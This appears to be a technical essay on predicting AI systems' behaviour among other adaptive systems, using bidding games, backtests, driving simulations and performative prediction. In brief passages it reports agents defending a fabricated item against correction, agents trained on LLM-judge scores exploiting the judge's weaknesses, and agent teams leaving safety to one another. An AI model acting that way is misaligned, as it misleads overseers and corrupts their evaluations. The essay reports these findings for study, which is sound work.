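# Predicting an AI system's behaviour among other adaptive AI systems

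## The prediction problem and a two-agent example

AI systems now set prices, bid in auctions, drive cars and request computing power, mostly alongside other AI systems in the same market or on the same road. Many of these other systems change their behaviour in response to what they observe. Predicting how one system will behave, and how well it will do, therefore requires some view of how the others will behave around it. The methods for this come from game theory, economics, control theory and machine learning, and differ mainly in their assumptions about the other systems.

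Some of these settings are already commercial. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes retail pricing systems that change prices many times a day against competitors' live prices. It also mentions Tesla's Autobidder, which bids into the electricity market on behalf of a large battery in South Australia, and Meta's and Google's advertising systems, which set bids and allocate budgets in real time. The advertising systems do not yet use language-model agents, which are large language models that take actions through tools or structured outputs over many steps.

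A forecast can predict the system's actions (such as its bids), an aggregate (such as the total load on a network or the market price), or the system's payoff. Predicting one correctly doesn't guarantee predicting the others correctly. A grid operator may forecast total demand well while knowing little about any single battery. A battery's owner may predict its bids exactly and still misjudge its earnings, because those also depend on everyone else's bids.

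### What a test of one system leaves out

Testing an AI system by itself is easiest. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complained in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. How much this isolation matters varies a good deal between cases.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on running small businesses, offers a fairly clean comparison between a model working alone and the same model working among others. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at one location. They share a pool of customers, see one another's prices and stock, can email each other, and are scored individually (*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*,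 2026). Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for the same three models in both versions.

| Model | Alone, six runs (dollars) | With the other two, four games (dollars) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 14,428 | 10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10,537 | 7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,235 | 8,094 | −12% |

The solo test correctly predicted the winner, but not how much each model would lose. The two weaker models swapped ranks, though a gap of 164 dollars over four games is too small to draw a conclusion from. Some of the loss can be explained without adaptation, since three machines were competing for the same customers. The figures are therefore evidence that the presence of other models affects a model's results, and weaker evidence that the models' reactions to each other do.

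The difference can be much larger. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the software caught. Software built by a team of nine copies of Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single copy. For another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, the drop was about 1 point, and on a different task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the models tested. An operator therefore can't predict a team's score by subtracting a standard correction from the solo result. These agents shared a goal, and the researchers attribute much of the gap to agents leaving system-wide safety to someone else. That mechanism is different from rivals reacting to each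 other's bids.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system over many rounds, since some failures take time to develop. They explain that this is hard because the number of possible joint states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and because outcomes are random, so a tester has to repeat each run. Results from a group of one size also may not apply to a group of another size. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), the strategies of Google's Gemini for one shared-resource game worked in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones. A company entering a real market usually can't test with its competitors' systems beforehand, so it needs a model of them.

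### Policies, payoffs and equilibria

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. For a battery that trades electricity, the policy might map the hour, the current price and the battery's charge to an amount to buy or sell. A *payoff* is the number that measures how well the system does, such as profit over a month.

The standard model of one decision-maker over time is the *Markov decision process*. At each step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, the system takes an action $a_t$, it collects a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities $P$ that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ then has the expected payoff

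$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the actions that $\pi$ may choose and the states that may follow from them. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The formula has no term for other decision-makers. If other batteries trade in the same market, $P$ and $r$ must account for their behaviour as part of the environment.

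A *Markov game* takes them out again. It has $n$ decision-makers, and both the next state and each one's reward depend on everyone's actions:

$$J_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_i(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n)\right],\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n).$$

The payoff of system $i$ now depends on every system's policy, so we cannot say how well its policy will do until we specify the others.

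If every other system keeps its policy fixed, the Markov game becomes an ordinary Markov decision process for the remaining system, because the others' actions are just one more source of chance. This assumes that the remaining system can observe the state, including anything the others' policies depend on. When another system changes its policy, the probabilities change too, and earlier data describe a process that no longer exists. Such a process is called *non-stationary*. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call multi-agent systems "deeply non-stationary" because each agent's behaviour may influence the others', and they add that no single party may have access to the state of the whole.

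A system's *best response* is the action or policy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each system, in which no system can gain by changing only its own policy, so each policy is a best response to the others. Real systems may not find an equilibrium, and a game may have several. An equilibrium can also be bad for the systems in it, as the example below shows.

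### How fast the others adapt

Here, an *adaptive system* is one whose behaviour changes in response to what others do. This change can happen in several ways, some much faster than others.

The fastest adaptation happens within a conversation. A language-model agent reads the interaction so far before it acts, so a rival's last move can alter its next one with no change to the underlying model. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents that made decisions in pairs moved towards their partners over repeated trials about as much as people did, but showed little of the reciprocal adjustment that occurs between two people. A forecaster needs to know how one agent reacts to another, and two groups can differ in this even when they match on average.

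Agents carry adaptations from one session to the next through memory, either in their own notes or in files they share. Reid and colleagues describe a case in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. The agents accepted a fabricated item, came to treat it as established fact, and then defended it against correction. Someone who studied only the latest session would have seen the agents relying on the item but found no sign of where it came from.

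Retraining is slower and changes the model itself. The other AI system may be a judge rather than a competitor. Developers often use a second language model to score an agent's work, and Reid and colleagues warn that training an agent on these scores favours behaviour that exploits the judge's weaknesses. The trained agent has adapted to the judge, but the change appears only when the developer releases the new version.

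Finally, an operator can rewrite an agent's prompt or replace its model. Rewriting a prompt takes minutes, and *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* also found that a simple persona in the prompt was enough to shift agents' risk taking systematically. Replacing the model is a bigger change, and the direction of its effect is harder to predict. Running alone in the vending test, Claude Opus 5.5 earned 9,235 dollars and its predecessor, Opus 5, earned 11,182, although the difference is smaller than the 2,094-dollar margin Andon Labs reports for Opus 5's average. An operator may also upgrade for reasons unrelated to any rival, which changes the rival's environment even though no one was responding to it. When operators copy whatever has earned most, they do respond to other agents, but through selection. In the simulations of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, such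 copying drove large groups towards selfish strategies and low joint welfare.

These speeds determine what a trial can detect. A one-day trial of a new bidding policy may detect the responses of rivals that react within the session, but it will almost certainly miss a competitor who reads the monthly figures and then changes a prompt. That slower response hardly matters to a forecast for the next hour, but it may matter more to a forecast for next year than anything the trial recorded.

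### The shared-capacity game

A small game makes it possible to compare forecasts in numbers. Several agents bid for a resource with a total capacity of 1, such as the computing power of one cluster for one hour. Each agent values a full unit at $V$. Agent $i$ submits a bid $x_i$, receives a share of the capacity in proportion to its bid, and pays the bid. If $X$ is the sum of all bids, agent $i$ earns

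$$u_i=V\,\frac{x_i}{X}-x_i .$$

Engineers know this rule as the Kelly mechanism. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses it to study how language models bid against each other. Because capacity is 1, $X$ is also the price of a full unit. The game therefore contains all three targets of prediction: the bid, the price $X$ and the payoff $u_i$.

If two agents have $V=2$ and both bid 0.1 in the logged past rounds, then $X=0.2$ and each agent receives half the capacity. That half is worth 1 to each agent, and each pays 0.1, so each earns 0.90.

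This arrangement works well for the pair. The agents always divide the whole capacity between them, so together they earn $2-X$, and any increase in their total bid reduces their joint payoff by the same amount. If both doubled their bids, each would pay more for the same share. But either agent can gain by raising its bid alone. If agent 1 bids 0.2 while agent 2 stays at 0.1, agent 1 gets two thirds of the capacity and earns $4/3-0.2\approx1.13$, while agent 2 drops to about 0.57. A pair of bids at 0.1 is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, even if the bids look steady in the logs.

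Agent 1's operator now decides to re-optimise it to earn as much as possible. The task is to predict agent 1's bid, the price, and agent 1's earnings once agent 2 has had time to react. The logs support a forecast only if agent 2 keeps bidding 0.1. Agent 1 never changed its bid in the logged rounds, so the logs contain no evidence about how agent 2 would react to a change. Agent 2 might be matching agent 1's restraint, ready to raise its bid as soon as agent 1 does, or it might equally be following a habit that has nothing to do with agent 1. Both kinds of agent would have produced the same logs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines more generally whether language-model agents condition their cooperation on the strategic situation or rely on relatively fixed defaults.

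### What do the others do when this system changes?

Every model that fills the gap does so by answering that question.

- In a *fixed-background model* they do nothing new, and agent 2 continues as in the past data.
- A *response function* has them shift by a definite amount for each change in the system's behaviour, and someone has to measure that amount.
- *Mean-field models* suit large populations, where one member's effect on the rest is negligible. They replace the individuals with a distribution of states or actions, which moves when many members change at once.
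- If the others run on nearly the same model with nearly the same instructions, they may make the same change at the same time, without reacting to anything.
- Equilibrium models of a few identifiable systems assume that the others re-optimise as well, and look for a point at which nobody gains by moving alone.
- A learning model gives each system a rule for updating its behaviour and follows the sequence round by round, whether or not it settles.
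- With language-model agents, a researcher can also put the actual models into the game and record what they do, under the particular prompts and histories of that experiment.

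## Treating the other systems as a fixed background

The simplest way to forecast a new policy is to assume that everyone else carries on as before. An analyst records what the others did over some past period, such as their bids, prices, movements or total load, and then runs the new policy against this record. If the log holds the others' behaviour $b_1,\dots,b_K$ on $K$ occasions, and $u(\pi,b)$ is the payoff of policy $\pi$ against behaviour $b$, the forecast is the average

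$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}u(\pi,b_k).$$

An operator can use this formula to evaluate one new policy or to search for the policy with the highest $\hat J$. Traders call the method backtesting, and driving researchers call it log replay. The method assumes only that the other systems' behaviour doesn't depend on $\pi$. Their logged behaviour can still vary from hour to hour, and the forecast averages over that variation.

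### The bidding game with a frozen rival

In the shared-capacity game, suppose the rival's bid stays at $B$. Agent 1 then chooses its bid $x$ to maximise $Vx/(x+B)-x$. At the best bid the derivative is zero, so $VB/(x+B)^2=1$, which gives

$$x^*=\sqrt{VB}-B.$$

With $V=2$ and the logged bid $B=0.1$, agent 1's best bid is 0.347. It would get 78% of the capacity, worth 1.55, and earn 1.21 after paying its bid. It earns 0.90 now, so re-optimising looks like a clear improvement. Ordinary randomness in the log would hardly change this. If agent 2 had bid 0.05 in half the rounds and 0.15 in the other half, agent 1's best bid would be 0.329 and its forecast earnings would be 1.23.

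But agent 2's operator has the same log and can do the same calculation. If both agents change their bids before reacting to the other's new bid, they each bid 0.347, split the capacity equally and earn 0.65. If agent 2 instead re-optimises after agent 1 has moved, its best response to 0.347 is $\sqrt{2\times0.347}-0.347=0.486$, which leaves agent 1 with 42% of the capacity and a payoff of 0.49.

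| What agent 2 does | Agent 2's bid | Price | Agent 1 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its logged bid (the forecast) | 0.100 | 0.447 | 1.21 |
| Re-optimises on the same log | 0.347 | 0.694 | 0.65 |
| Replies to agent 1's new bid | 0.486 | 0.833 | 0.49 |

Agent 1 bids 0.347 in every row, so its operator predicted its action perfectly. But the price and payoff forecasts were badly wrong, and in the last two rows agent 1 earns less than the 0.90 it started with.

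### Where the error comes from

Trivedi and co-authors separate what a fixed-background forecast includes from what it leaves out. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, use the chain rule to describe what happens when a system changes a parameter $\theta$ of its policy:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\left.\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}\right|_{\text{others fixed}}+\sum_{j}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\pi_j}\cdot\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}.$$

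The forecast contains the first term and omits the sum. With one rival, the omitted part is roughly a product of three quantities:

$$\text{error}\approx\underbrace{\Delta\theta}_{\text{change in own behaviour}}\times\underbrace{\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}}_{\text{strength of the reaction}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\pi_j}}_{\text{effect of the reaction on the payoff}}.$$

Agent 1 raises its bid by 0.247, and agent 2 responds by raising its own by 0.386, or 1.56 for each unit of agent 1's increase. Each unit of agent 2's increase costs agent 1 an average of 1.86. Agent 2's response therefore costs agent 1 a total of 0.72 (0.247 × 1.56 × 1.86), which is the difference between the forecast of 1.21 and the result of 0.49.

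The word "average" matters because the changes are large. Agent 1 loses 3.47 per unit for the first small increase in agent 2's bid, but only 1.00 per unit for the last. Applying the initial rate to the whole increase would predict a loss of 1.34, nearly twice the actual loss.

The strength of the reaction is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and agent 1's operator would need an experiment to do it. The figure of 1.56 is also right only if everything agent 2 did was a reaction to agent 1. If agent 2's operator was going to re-optimise anyway, agent 2 would have gone from 0.1 to 0.347 without seeing any change in agent 1. Only the further step to 0.486 would then be a reaction, and it accounts for 0.17 of the 0.72.

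The problem is worse when a policy is chosen by optimising on a log than when the log is used only to evaluate a policy chosen for other reasons. The search favours whatever looks profitable on the log, and in this game a high bid looks profitable because the frozen agent 2 doesn't defend its share.

### Backtests and replayed auctions

*Towards Evology* (2023), which describes a simulated market of US mutual funds, states that a backtest assumes the strategy does not influence the data used to evaluate it. This is nearly true for a small order in a busy market. But a large order uses up the offers at the best prices, and other traders then face a different market.

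Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, studied the effect of one large order in two simulated markets. The first replayed an hour of real order data containing 86,615 events. They inserted a purchase in 100 runs and a sale in another 100, each twice the size of the best available offer or bid. Their replay was more careful than a simple backtest, because the new order removed existing orders from the simulated order book. The price jumped and then drifted back towards the path it would have taken without the order. It returned to that path after the sales, but after the purchases it came close and did not settle there.

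The second market contained 100 simple simulated traders, who estimated the share's value from noisy information and placed partly random orders. The large order took everything on offer within 1% of the best price. Balch and his co-authors ran each of 100 trials twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without, so any difference had to come from the order. This time the price moved to a new level and stayed there. The researchers suggest that the simulated traders valued another share differently because they now held different numbers of shares. Some traders were also willing to accept the current market price, which the large order had moved.

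The difference would matter to a fund selling a large holding in pieces. The fund would expect the price to recover between sales if it relied on the replay, but not if it relied on the interactive market. However, the two markets also differed in traders, price history and the size of the inserted order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reactions. Balch and colleagues said they couldn't tell which market was more realistic, since nobody can observe how a real market would have developed without the order. They noted, though, that a lasting price change agreed better with existing models of market impact.

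An advertiser can replay past auctions in much the same way, counting a win whenever the new policy's bid is higher than the highest competing bid. This requires knowing the highest competing bid. An advertiser that has only its own results knows, after losing, that somebody bid more, but may not know how much more.

If the competing bids or the payoff rule are missing, the analyst can instead reweight past results, provided the old policy chose its bids partly at random. Each logged result gets the weight $\pi_{\text{new}}(a)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$, where $a$ is the bid that produced it, so a result counts for more if the new policy is more likely than the old one to make that bid. This wouldn't help agent 1, which always bid 0.1 and so has no result for 0.347 to reweight. Even with varied bids in the log, rivals may respond differently to an occasional high bid than to a policy that bids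 high every day. Trivedi and colleagues list reweighted logs as one possible way to evaluate a deployed system, but call extending the method to strategic counterparties an open problem.

The evidence for auctions is thinner than for driving. Trivedi and co-authors cite a 2015 method by Nekipelov and others that infers advertisers' values by assuming that advertisers learn and adapt their bids. They also report that advertising platforms have repeatedly adjusted their auctions in response to automated bidders. Both are reasons to doubt a forecast made by replaying past auctions, but neither shows how large its error would be.

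### Driving among recorded cars

Driving researchers can run the same scene with recorded cars and then with reactive ones. nuPlan, a common test that draws on roughly 1,300 hours of recorded driving, offers both modes. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes them. In replay, other vehicles follow their logged paths whatever the tested car does. In the reactive mode, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed and the gap to the car ahead. The developers left pedestrians and cyclists out of the reactive mode because their behaviour is hard to model.

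Replay goes wrong when the tested car leaves the path that the human driver took. If it brakes earlier, a recorded car behind it keeps its recorded speed and may hit it. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,636 nuPlan scenes in which the tested car turned a different way, shifted sideways or changed speed. Under replay, the tested car collided with another road user in 83% of these scenes. An average of 0.98 other road users per scene were at fault in such collisions under replay, compared with 0.14 to 0.62 when a learned traffic model controlled them, depending on which of six models was used.

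The 83% comes from scenes the researchers deliberately chose because replay would produce a conflict that a reasonable driver could avoid, so it is not a failure rate for ordinary driving tests. *REINS* (2026), which presents a system for planning a car's path in real time, reports a much smaller effect. On recorded highway traffic, making the cars within 50 metres reactive raised that system's collision rate from 6.12% to 6.94%, and raised the rate for Plan-R1, the strongest competing system, from 12.78% to 15.36%. If the reactive version is the better guide, replay ranked the two systems correctly but slightly underestimated both collision rates. Highway driving probably involves less negotiation than a busy junction.

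*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path, in 1,000 harder situations with dense traffic, merges and difficult turns. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, it scores up to 100 for comfort and position in the lane. PPO learned to drive by reinforcement learning among copies of itself. SMART imitates recorded human driving, and PDM and IDM follow rules.

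| Planner | Recorded traffic | IDM traffic | PPO traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 38.81 | 46.69 | 59.53 |
| SMART | 37.65 | 27.72 | 33.29 |
| PDM | 20.60 | 23.99 | 29.06 |
| IDM | 12.13 | 15.05 | 20.52 |

Three of the four planners did worse among recorded cars than in either kind of reactive traffic. The fixed background therefore looks too pessimistic for these planners, though it was too optimistic in the bidding game. The results differ because a rival that reacts by raising its bid costs agent 1 money, whereas a driver who reacts by braking for the tested car helps it avoid a crash.

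SMART is the exception, trailing PPO by about 1 point in recorded traffic but by 19 points in IDM traffic. SMART learned from human recordings, so it may stay closer to the logged path, where replay is most accurate. A developer who tested only with replay would have considered the two planners almost equal.

PPO's 59.53 shouldn't count as its true score either, since it was driving among the only kind of traffic it had trained with. Reactive traffic isn't automatically realistic. *CaRL* (2025) reports that in nuPlan, a car following the human driver's recorded path scores 93.5 under replay and 80.3 in IDM traffic. The human drove that path among real cars, so the 13-point drop probably reflects unrealistic traffic more than bad driving. CaRL's own planner, which learned by reinforcement learning, scored 91.3 under replay and 90.6 in IDM traffic, so the type of traffic hardly affected its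 score.

Two studies have replaced IDM with traffic models that learned from recordings. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, found that the change reversed the ranking of some planners. On a set of difficult scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed dropped from 75.19 to 67.33, while PlanTF, which imitates human drivers, rose from 60.34 to 73.41. Most of the learned planners improved. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, tested 14 planners with a different learned traffic model and found that nearly all the overall scores fell, although many planners did better in lane changes and turns. The studies' different results for learned planners suggest that the details of the traffic model matter a lot.

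The scoring may also cause part of these shifts. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) notes that some driving metrics penalise any departure from the human driver's logged path. As the other cars react more, that path becomes harder to follow, so a planner can lose points without driving badly.

Given these difficulties, some researchers choose replay. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) treats reactive cars as essential for training but uses recorded ones for testing, so that errors in the traffic model don't affect the score and others can reproduce the result. *DriveE2E* (2025) also uses replay because recorded paths are realistic, and accepts that the other vehicles won't react. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses replay even in training, because its reward compares the car with the human's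 recorded path, which would stop being a valid reference if the surrounding cars moved differently. These are good reasons to use replay when comparing two versions of a planner, but they don't make the score a forecast of how the car will do on a real road.

A better statistical fit to the log does not solve the problem, because a model can reproduce what people did in the recorded situation and still be poor at predicting what they would do in a different one. Zhang and colleagues found this with the learned model SMART, which they used to simulate traffic. When SMART controlled every car, including the tested one, it closely matched the recordings and produced 0.01 at-fault collisions per scene. When the tested car followed its own path instead, the figure rose to 0.14.

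### Static benchmarks and the gap after deployment

Many AI benchmarks also use a fixed background. Trivedi and colleagues describe an evaluation as a pair $(\mathcal D,\mu)$, where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of interactions in the test and $\mu$ is the scoring rule. The evaluation is static if $\mathcal D$ doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$ being tested, and dynamic if the other participants change their policies in response to $\pi$, so that the distribution becomes $\mathcal D_\pi$. The distinction makes no difference for a set of mathematics problems, which stay the same however well a model solves them, but it matters for a negotiation test with a scripted opponent, because a real opponent may adapt to the model. Adding more scripted opponents makes the test broader but leaves it static.

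A good dynamic test is hard to build, and Trivedi and co-authors say none yet meets all their requirements. The counterparties must adapt strategically. The designer must decide how many levels of "what does the other expect me to do" reasoning to include, specify which equilibrium the test is meant to measure, and make scores comparable between different groups of counterparties.

Their broader argument is that deployment changes the environment a system was built for. They call this *endogenous non-stationarity*: putting policy $\pi$ into use causes others to adapt, and their adaptation changes the transition probabilities or the rewards. In symbols, $P_\pi(s'\mid s,a)\neq P(s'\mid s,a)$ or $R_\pi(s,a)\neq R(s,a)$. A seasonal change in demand doesn't count, because it would have happened anyway. They then define the *train-test-deploy gap* as

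$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=J_{\text{train}}(\pi)-J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi),$$

where the first payoff uses the historical distribution and the second the distribution that follows from deploying $\pi$. For agent 1 bidding 0.347 against a rival that replies, the gap is 0.72.

They also make a stronger claim, that optimisation can be *self-undermining*: a change that improves the payoff on historical data lowers it in deployment. They sketch a proof for the case in which the other systems play best responses, those responses vary smoothly, and the adaptations hurt the deployed system. If the reactions are strong enough, the loss they cause exceeds the direct gain.

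The bidding game shows that a large gap between forecast and actual payoff doesn't by itself mean self-undermining. Suppose agent 2 always plays its best response. Raising agent 1's bid from 0.1 to 0.347 increases its forecast payoff, calculated from the log, from 0.90 to 1.21 and its actual payoff from 0.35 to 0.49. The forecast is much too high at both bids, but the recommendation to bid more is correct. Suppose instead that agent 2 was matching agent 1's restraint and plays a best response only once agent 1 raises its bid. Agent 1's actual payoff then falls from 0.90 to 0.49, so the recommendation is bad. The operator can't tell from the log whether agent 2 behaves this way.

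*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Its appendix collects evidence that people, institutions and algorithms adapt to deployed systems. For example, insurers set premiums from monitored driving, which gives drivers a reason to drive differently, and websites adjust to each change in search rankings. The paper doesn't calculate $J_{\text{train}}-J_{\text{deploy}}$ for any of these cases. The cases support the claim that adaptation is common, but an operator can't use them to estimate how far off a particular forecast will be.

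The authors concede that the adaptations may be small for weakly capable systems, and that the gap could then stay within bounds. They expect it to become a bigger problem as systems get more capable, since a system that exploits a pattern more fully gives others more reason to change it. This is plausible, but capability is only one influence on the gap. A crude bidding program that buys half the capacity can provoke a large reaction, while a sophisticated one that buys very little may provoke none. The appendix's conclusion that test performance "does not predict deployment performance" once others adapt therefore seems too strong. In the highway comparison, replay came within a few percentage points of the reactive result.

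One reply to this argument is that developers could model the adaptation too. Trivedi and co-authors answer that deployment creates situations with no precedent in the data, that people may react to the forecast itself, and that the number of joint behaviours grows too fast to model fully. These are reasons to expect errors in any model of the other systems, but they don't show that such a model would do worse than one that assumes the other systems don't react at all.

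### When a fixed background is good enough

Because the error is the product of the three quantities, it is small whenever any one of them is close to zero. If the new policy barely differs from the old one, the other systems have little to react to. If a car exactly repeats the human's path, for example, the recorded traffic is correct.

The reaction itself will be weak if the system has little influence on the others. A household battery that charges an hour later gives a power station no reason to change its bids. A reaction that comes after the forecast period doesn't matter either. The model is also adequate if the others can't observe the system's actions, but this condition is easy to misjudge. Agent 2, for example, can work out agent 1's bid without seeing it. After agent 1 moves, agent 2 still pays 0.1 but receives only about 22% of the capacity. Dividing 0.1 by that share gives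 total bids of 0.447, and subtracting agent 2's own bid leaves 0.347 for agent 1.

A small market share does not justify treating the other systems as fixed if many of them change at once. Suppose 100 agents each bid 0.01 for the capacity, still with $V=2$. The price is 1 and each agent earns 0.0100. One operator considers bidding 10% more and correctly calculates that this would raise the price by only 0.1%, so it forecasts a payoff of 0.0110. If all 100 operators raise their bids for the same reason, the price rises by 10%, everyone's share stays the same, and each agent earns 0.0090. Each operator loses 10% instead of gaining the roughly 10% it forecast, even though it was right about its own effect on the price.

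Trivedi and colleagues cite earlier work on automated appliances that respond together to the same electricity price signal. When the price jumps, they all withdraw together, which can make demand oscillate even though no single appliance has a noticeable effect on the grid. An operator who treats other systems as fixed because its own is a small share of the total therefore also needs to know how many others receive the same signal or use the same software.

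## Adding a measured reaction to the system's own actions

The smallest fix for a fixed-background forecast is to replace the fixed record of the other systems' behaviour with a response function, a rule that gives their behaviour for each policy the system being predicted might adopt. The analyst doesn't need to know why the other systems react, or even how many there are. But someone has to measure their reactions, and those reactions must not change after they are measured.

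### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal version. It defines a prediction as *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution $\mathcal D$. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with $\mathcal D(\theta)$, the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss of that model on a data point $z$. For a system that earns money, the loss is the payoff with a minus sign. A model is *performatively stable* if

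$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

and *performatively optimal* if

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable model is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce. The formulas differ only in whether the data change as $\theta$ varies in the minimization. An operator who retrains regularly without accounting for reactions can at best reach a stable model. Finding an optimal one requires some knowledge of $\mathcal D(\cdot)$.

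### Both points in the bidding game

Suppose agent 1 in the shared-capacity game still values a full unit at 2, but agent 2 now values it at 1. (If both valued it at 2, the stable and optimal points would coincide.) Agent 2's response function gives its best bid when agent 1 bids $x$, which is $\sqrt{x}-x$ for $x$ below 1 and zero otherwise.

Agent 1's operator could ignore the measured reaction and retrain repeatedly, each time choosing the best reply to agent 2's latest bid and then waiting for agent 2 to react. If agent 1 starts at 0.1, agent 2 bids 0.216. Agent 1's next two bids are 0.441 and 0.445, and the bids settle at 0.444 for agent 1 and 0.222 for agent 2. Agent 1 then gets two thirds of the capacity and earns 0.89. This is the stable point, and it is also a Nash equilibrium because each bid is a best response to the other.

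Alternatively, the operator can put the response function into the payoff before optimising. The two bids add up to $x+(\sqrt{x}-x)=\sqrt{x}$, so agent 1 earns

$$u_1(x)=\frac{2x}{\sqrt{x}}-x=2\sqrt{x}-x,$$

which is highest at $x=1$. Agent 2 then drops out.

| | Agent 1's bid | Agent 2's bid | Price | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
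| Optimal point | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0 |

Agent 1's optimal bid is 1 because a bid that high keeps agent 2 out. In the logs it looks like a mistake, since agent 1 keeps paying 1 for capacity that nobody else is bidding for. If agent 2 stayed at zero, as a fixed-background calculation assumes, agent 1 could bid 0.01, still get everything and earn 1.99. But agent 2 would respond to that bid with 0.09, and agent 1 would earn 0.19. Game theorists call this arrangement, in which one player commits first and the other responds, a Stackelberg equilibrium. Perdomo and colleagues show that it matches their optimal point when people adapt to a classifier after an institution has deployed it.

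### When repeated retraining settles

Retraining produces a sequence of models. Each new one, $\theta_{t+1}$, has the lowest average loss on $\mathcal D(\theta_t)$, the data that the previous one generated. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this sequence converges to a unique stable point if $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma<1$. The three constants are:

- $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity of the data. It limits how far the distribution moves for each unit of change in $\theta$. They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
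- $\beta$, the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change, and so how hard new data pull on the model.
- $\gamma$, the strong convexity of the loss, or how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The sharper the curve, the less the best model moves for a given pull.

A change of 1 in the model therefore moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, which moves the best model for that data by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the one before.

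Near the stable point of the bidding game, $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, the part of $\beta$ that concerns the data is 1.5, and $\gamma$ is 3. With these values $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.125, so each round leaves about an eighth of the remaining error, which is why the bids settled so quickly. But the theorem requires constants that hold everywhere, and this game has none, because agent 2's response gets steeper without limit as bids approach zero, and agent 1's loss has no curvature once agent 2 bids nothing.

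This matters more for another of their results, which says that every optimal point is within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every stable one, where $L_z$ is how fast the loss changes with the data. With the local constants, this bound would put agent 1's optimal bid within 0.33 of its stable bid, but the actual distance is 0.56. An operator who estimates the constants near the current policy can use them to predict whether retraining will settle after a small disturbance. The estimates are much less useful for predictions about a very different policy.

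Retraining can fail completely if the outcome jumps in response to a small change in the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 otherwise. The retrained model's prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a real jump in Wisconsin's public schools, where the likelihood of graduating changed abruptly at the predicted score below which schools assign help.

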